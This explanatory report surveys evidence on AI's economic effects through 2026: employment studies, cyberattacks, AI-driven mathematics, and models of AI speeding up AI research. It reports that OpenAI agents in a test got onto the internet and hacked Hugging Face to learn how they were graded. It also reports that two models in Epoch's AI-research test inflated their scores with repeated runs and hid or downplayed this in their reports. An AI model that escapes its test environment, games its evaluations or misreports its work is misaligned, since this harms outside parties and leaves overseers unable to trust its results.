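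AI users reported saving about 3% of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found essentially no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Only a small fraction of the time savings translated into higher wages. AI also created new tasks for about 8% of workers, and some of these took up time, such as teachers checking whether students had written their own homework.

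This result is precise, but it measures pay and hours rather than output. If a worker finishes a report early and uses the remaining time to improve it, the improvement doesn't appear in payroll records. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could complete long pieces of work alone.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives believed they had made larger gains than their revenue showed, and the researchers attribute the difference to revenue taking time to catch up. That may be right, but executives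 who have just paid for AI also have a motive to think it is working.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

A change too small to move national averages can still be abrupt for one group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) tracks employment by age across occupations sorted by how much of the work AI could do. It uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States.

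After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew for older workers in the same jobs. Employment of software developers in the younger group had dropped nearly 20% from its peak by July 2025. The paper's November 2025 version estimates that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell 16% relative to those in the least exposed ones. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

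Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested this by comparing jobs within the same firm in the same month, so a bad year for the whole firm can't explain why its young programmers fared worse than its young salespeople. The pattern also remained when they left out technology firms.

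That test doesn't rule out every other explanation. A firm that needs to save money may stop hiring junior programmers first because they take the longest to train. The decline had also already begun by September 2023, when under 4% of businesses used AI to produce anything, so AI probably explains the later part of the decline better than the start.

Few businesses say AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census Bureau's survey around the end of 2025, 2.0% said AI had reduced their total employment over the past six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 95.7% reported no change. These answers could be accurate even if AI has reduced employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, since they are a small part of total employment. A firm that replaces a retiring manager but not a departing trainee also may not think of AI as having reduced its workforce.

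### Missing capabilities or slow institutions

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, argued that large companies haven't handed their work over to AI because AI can't yet do it. He disagrees with most explanations for slow uptake so far, which blame people and organizations.

Patel's main complaint is that models don't learn on the job. A new employee may be nearly useless for the first few months, then become valuable by finding out what customers want and learning from small mistakes. A model starts each session with about as little knowledge of the company as it had at the start of the last one, apart from any notes someone has given it. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, which wouldn't work however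 good the instructions were.

In a later essay, Patel argues that companies would very quickly adopt an AI worker as good as a person, if one existed. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is very expensive and they risk choosing badly. The AI worker would be much easier to hire. It could read all the company's documents within minutes, and once one copy had learned the job, every copy would know it.

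Some of the evidence supports him. Chatterji and colleagues found that use of ChatGPT Enterprise sped up in early 2026 among all its customers at once, regardless of when they had signed up. If use depended mainly on each firm learning to reorganize, it should have sped up at different times in different firms. The simultaneous change suggests that something improved for everyone. Better models are the obvious candidate, though a new feature or a change in OpenAI's pricing could have had the same effect.

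But people with similar jobs and access to the same models use them very differently, which missing capabilities can't explain. In the 2024 US survey, 83% of workers whose employer encouraged AI used it, compared with 7% of those who reported no encouragement. Part of this gap presumably exists because employers encourage AI where it is most useful. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that among Danish workers in the same occupations, use was much higher where employers encouraged it.

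The two explanations apply to different decisions. An accountant's decision to ask a chatbot for help depends heavily on habit and on what the employer allows. A firm's decision to hand the accountant's whole job to AI, which is Patel's main concern, depends first on whether AI can do the job. Even if it can, institutions would cause some delay, because companies have contracts, insurance and professional licenses for human employees and would need equivalents for AI.

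If Patel is right about whole jobs, slow uptake so far is poor evidence that uptake will stay slow. The present would resemble the years when aircraft kept improving but couldn't yet cross the Atlantic. In 2025 he guessed there was an even chance that AI would gain the missing ability, learning white-collar work as easily as a person does, by 2032.

### How the predictions have fared

Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66% productivity gain over ten years is compatible with the national statistics, but workers' reports are already hard to reconcile with his expectation that AI would be profitable in only 4.6% of tasks by the end of the decade. The work in which they used AI in August 2026 would have taken about 7.4% of their hours without it. His estimate of the saving on each task is much closer to what workers report. He assumed 27%, and they report saving about 28% of the time on that work.

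At his labor share of 53.5%, a 2.1% saving in hours would raise total factor productivity by about 1.1% if workers turned all the saved time into output, which is well above his forecast for the whole decade. His forecast can still be right if much of that time goes to longer breaks, extra polish or checking AI's mistakes, and the Danish study and the executives' answers suggest that a good deal of it does.

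Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI use to spread much faster than real changes in how organizations work, and so far it has. Their claim that 2027 would look much like 2025 also seems likely to hold for most workplaces. The data can't yet support their longer-term forecast that the transition will take decades, because four years of shallow use could be the start of either a ten-year transition or a forty-year one.

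National figures so far give the least support to predictions of sudden effects. In May 2025, Amodei warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within one to five years. The one-year version of that prediction has already failed, and the five-year version runs until 2030. Employment has fallen by 16% in relative terms among the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs, which is in the direction he predicted but far smaller. The threshold model is harder to judge because it predicts little effect until AI becomes good enough for many users at once. The lack of much change in the statistics is therefore not evidence for the model and only weak evidence against it.

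Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or almost half a percentage point a year. They also expect it to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Firms have predicted their own adoption well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the share using it by the end of June was in line with that. Predicting AI's effect on output is harder, and most of the surveyed executives had seen no effect in the previous three years.

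## Effects that do not wait for organizations to change

Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, largely because companies were slow to adopt them. Most of AI's economic benefits will probably come through companies too. But criminals, mathematicians and AI researchers can use a better model almost as soon as they get it, so some of AI's effects could arrive much sooner.

### Attackers can adopt AI immediately

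Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument for slow change doesn't cover people who use AI to cause harm. They explained why in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. Their forecast about jobs depends on how slowly organizations adopt technology, and attackers don't have to wait for that. They think the danger from misuse depends instead on the "offense-defense balance", meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

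Attackers can also use less reliable AI than most businesses can, because they lose little when an attempt fails. No company would let AI answer its customers if 99% of the answers were wrong. But if each attempt to break into a network independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting in within 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance within 500.

Defenders are mostly organizations. To protect itself, a hospital may have to find all its old servers, test each software update in case it disables medical equipment, and train thousands of staff. Slow organizational change delays the benefits of AI, but in cybersecurity it also leaves people exposed to attacks for longer.

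#### The attacks of fall 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software that security professionals had developed to test their own organizations' defenses. They ran it with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

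Figures from Japan suggest how fast such attacks can increase. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches apparently involved AI, but a single flaw in widely used software can also produce hundreds of reports at once, so the increase may not all be due to AI and may not last.

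AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no novel weaknesses, and that AI tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. It also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

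AI can have a sudden effect without doing anything original. Suppose it costs a criminal $5,000 in skilled labor to break into a company's network. The criminal could profit from attacking a bank, but not a dentist who might pay a $2,000 ransom. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the dentist becomes a target, along with every other business of about the same size. Under the threshold model, attacks could rise abruptly even if the cost fell smoothly.

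#### Can defenders keep up?

AI also helps defenders. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the volunteers and companies who maintain Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where to look on systems that haven't been updated. As of early November, experts had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in vulnerabilities found.

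Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, finds that slightly more or better defenses can compensate for enormous growth in the scale of attacks by AI agents that each try something different or learn from earlier failures.

For example, a network might have three independent defenses, each of which stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, so one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If AI lets an attacker make 1,000 attempts instead of 10, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% to 63%. Adding two more defenses of the same quality brings it back to 1%, because each new defense forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

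Real defenses are rarely independent, since one stolen administrator password may get an attacker past several of them. Still, the example supports the NCSC's advice. Organizations with several good defenses may withstand many more attacks, but those that have neglected the basics are at serious risk.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, does about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. A company that restricts access to a dangerous new model may therefore give defenders only about half a year before attackers can download something similar. In early December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models had changed the risks for all organizations.

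AI's cybersecurity skills improved faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they wrote that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in particular fields. They now call cyberattacks an urgent risk, though they aren't certain that AI has shifted the balance toward attackers.

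They also said they had paid too little attention to harm that occurs while companies develop and test AI. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. This is a problem for the framework in *AI as Normal Technology*, where benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, because the agents harmed Hugging Face before anyone had deployed them.

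Criminals still have to negotiate ransoms, launder money and find buyers for stolen data, and faster hacking doesn't do much to speed these up. The total amount they steal may therefore rise more slowly than the number of break-ins. An attacker who only wants to shut down a power station doesn't need to do any of these things.

### Results that a computer can check

Hacking suits AI agents partly because they can tell at once whether an attempt has worked. Mathematics has a similar advantage, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean.

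Progress on famous mathematical problems has sped up sharply. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

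Such a ranking measures fame better than importance, and it gives an easy problem the same weight as a very hard one. But the increase is too large for the choice of problems to explain. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures listed on Wikipedia to estimate that a notable conjecture had about an even chance of remaining open for 100 years. At that rate, about one problem on a list of 100 would be solved every 17 months, so the recent pace is roughly 90 times as fast. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate. For example, a conjecture that someone proves within a month is unlikely to become famous. Even if the true earlier rate were several times higher, the change would still be a discontinuity.

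Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. This suggests that AI is good at more than finding counterexamples, which a computer can look for by searching through huge numbers of cases for one that breaks a rule.

#### Why cheap checking matters

In October 2026, OpenAI released one model's results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of computing, which the paper very roughly estimates cost $100 to $1,000.

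A failure rate of 91% would be ruinous in most kinds of work. It was tolerable here because attempts were cheap and, for the 42% of results that came with a complete Lean proof, a computer could do the checking. In general,

*cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate*

The table compares a proof that a computer can check with an idea that someone has to test in a laboratory. The costs are illustrative, and each attempt produces something to check.

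| | Cost of an attempt | Cost of checking | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | $500 | close to $0 | 9% | $5,600 |
| Laboratory idea | $500 | $100,000 | 9% | $1.12 million |
| Laboratory idea, cheaper attempts | $50 | $100,000 | 9% | $1.11 million |
| Laboratory idea, better attempts | $500 | $100,000 | 45% | $223,000 |

When testing an idea costs far more than generating it, making ideas ten times cheaper to generate saves almost nothing, but making them five times more likely to work cuts the cost of each success by 80%. AI could still speed up chemistry or medicine a lot, but only by choosing experiments well or making them cheaper. Trying thousands of ideas and discarding the failures, as in mathematics, would not be enough.

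The advantage extends to some other work, such as programming and circuit design, but automatic tests there are less complete than a proof checker. A program can pass all its tests and still do something its users didn't want.

#### What the new mathematics has changed

So far, the sudden change has been in who does mathematical research. djbinder writes that most mathematicians are shocked and disoriented, and compares their experience to that of Go players after computers surpassed them. The mathematicians' situation seems worse, because a theorem only needs to be proved once, while Go players can still compete with one another.

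The effect on everyone else is close to zero. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects some uses once mathematicians understand the new ideas, because mathematical progress eventually helps the rest of science and technology. Reaching those uses could take a long time, and people may have to do much of the work. No organization had to change for the proofs to appear, but companies will still have to turn them into any products.

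This pace probably can't last either. If AI kept resolving 32 of these problems every six months, it would finish the list in about another year. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that good open problems are becoming scarce because AI is using them up like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a remote digit of pi, but mathematicians would learn nothing from solving most of them.

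### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research could have much wider effects than mathematics, because better AI might help produce still better AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic both develop and use the AI in this case, so they don't have to wait for customers to reorganize.

Baily and colleagues call a technology that makes research more efficient an "invention of a method of invention". It can do this by improving how researchers observe, analyze, communicate or organize their work. This kind of technology makes new ideas easier to find, whereas a general-purpose technology raises growth through its users' inventions. If a company develops four useful drugs a year and a new instrument lets it develop six, it gains two extra drugs every year, as long as new drugs don't become harder to find.

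A microscope can speed up discovery, but it can't use those discoveries to design a better microscope. AI might be able to use the discoveries it helps make to design better AI, and a simple model shows what would follow.

#### The feedback model

Suppose that AI capability depends on all the research that anyone has done so far:

*capability ∝ (cumulative research effort)ʳ*

Each doubling of cumulative effort then produces *r* doublings of capability, so doubling capability once requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*). That is about 1.4 times as much effort if *r* is 2, and four times as much if *r* is 0.5.

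Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that an AI with twice the capability does it twice as fast. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but the work goes twice as fast, so

*time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)*

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a year.

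| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long as the last | about 18,000 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | about 1,000 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.5 years |

Capability rises without a jump even when *r* is well above 1, as Alexander and his coauthors argue about their own forecast. But it rises so steeply that a year's delay in responding could matter a great deal.

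The slow cases look slower than they would be in practice because the model assumes that companies never buy more computers. AI companies have in fact been adding them rapidly. AI researchers would also still be useful when *r* is 0.5. If the same number of people worked at the same speed without them, each doubling would take four times as long as the last instead of twice as long.

#### Estimates of *r*

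Nobody can yet measure *r* for research that AI does alone, so estimates come mostly from the history of software. In computer vision, for example, one can compare the growth in research effort with the fall in the computing power a program needs to reach the same accuracy. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

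The median implies that progress would speed up only slightly with each doubling. The estimates range from a near standstill to a thousandfold improvement in two and a half years, so we can't tell from them whether feedback would be explosive. *r* could also start above 1 and later fall below it, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

#### The limit from computing power

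AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, because they often can't tell whether a training method works until they train a model with it. If AI does the thinking but the supply of chips stays fixed, a more capable AI may spend much of its time waiting for results.

The model can include this by giving AI labor a weight *w* in research and experiments the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. Doubling capability then speeds up research by only 2^*w*, so

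*time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − w)*

If *r* is 2 and thinking and experiments matter equally, *w* is 0.5 and every doubling takes the same time, so feedback that would have been explosive produces steady growth instead. If *r* is 1.2, progress speeds up only when *w* is above 0.83, unless the estimate of *r* already allows for the shortage of experiments. If neither thinking nor experiments can replace the other, that shortage could limit progress even more.

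Better AI could partly get around this limit. It might choose more informative experiments, or learn from small models what researchers now learn only from large ones. More efficient training methods would also let the same chips run more experiments. Companies can also buy more chips, but chip factories and power stations take years to build, so once AI research needed more of them, it would again depend on slow physical investment.

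OpenAI's researchers already use AI heavily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company's research organization records 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labor, up from less than one in June 2026. This figure measures time spent rather than results, so it doesn't mean that research is going four times as fast. The tenth of researchers who use AI most each use an amount that would cost an outside customer over $7,000 a day.

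#### Can AI do the research yet?

The feedback model assumes that AI can do the whole job of a researcher. The research group Epoch AI tested something close to this in October 2026 by asking two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new way to train AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips, equivalent to running one chip for about four months. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method from human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that method or had internet access.

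Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure falls to 15% when we compare Sol's method with the human one after similar training time and exclude gains that came from breaking the spirit of the task. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a higher score. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

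This shows why AI research is harder to automate than mathematics, although both produce results that a computer can score. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, while an experiment's score can rise by luck. Epoch's researchers had to examine each result themselves, and if people have to do that for every AI experiment, their time will limit how fast the research can go.

Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better, but still fell short of it. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the original paper. The models therefore had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying it out.

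The test covers only one task, and it set a high standard because Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded, while most ideas that human researchers try probably fail. A fairer comparison would also give several human teams the same task and resources and count how many matched the published method. The result is good evidence that AI could not reliably replace AI researchers in 2026, but it doesn't show how long that will remain true. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on the task than models would have a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.
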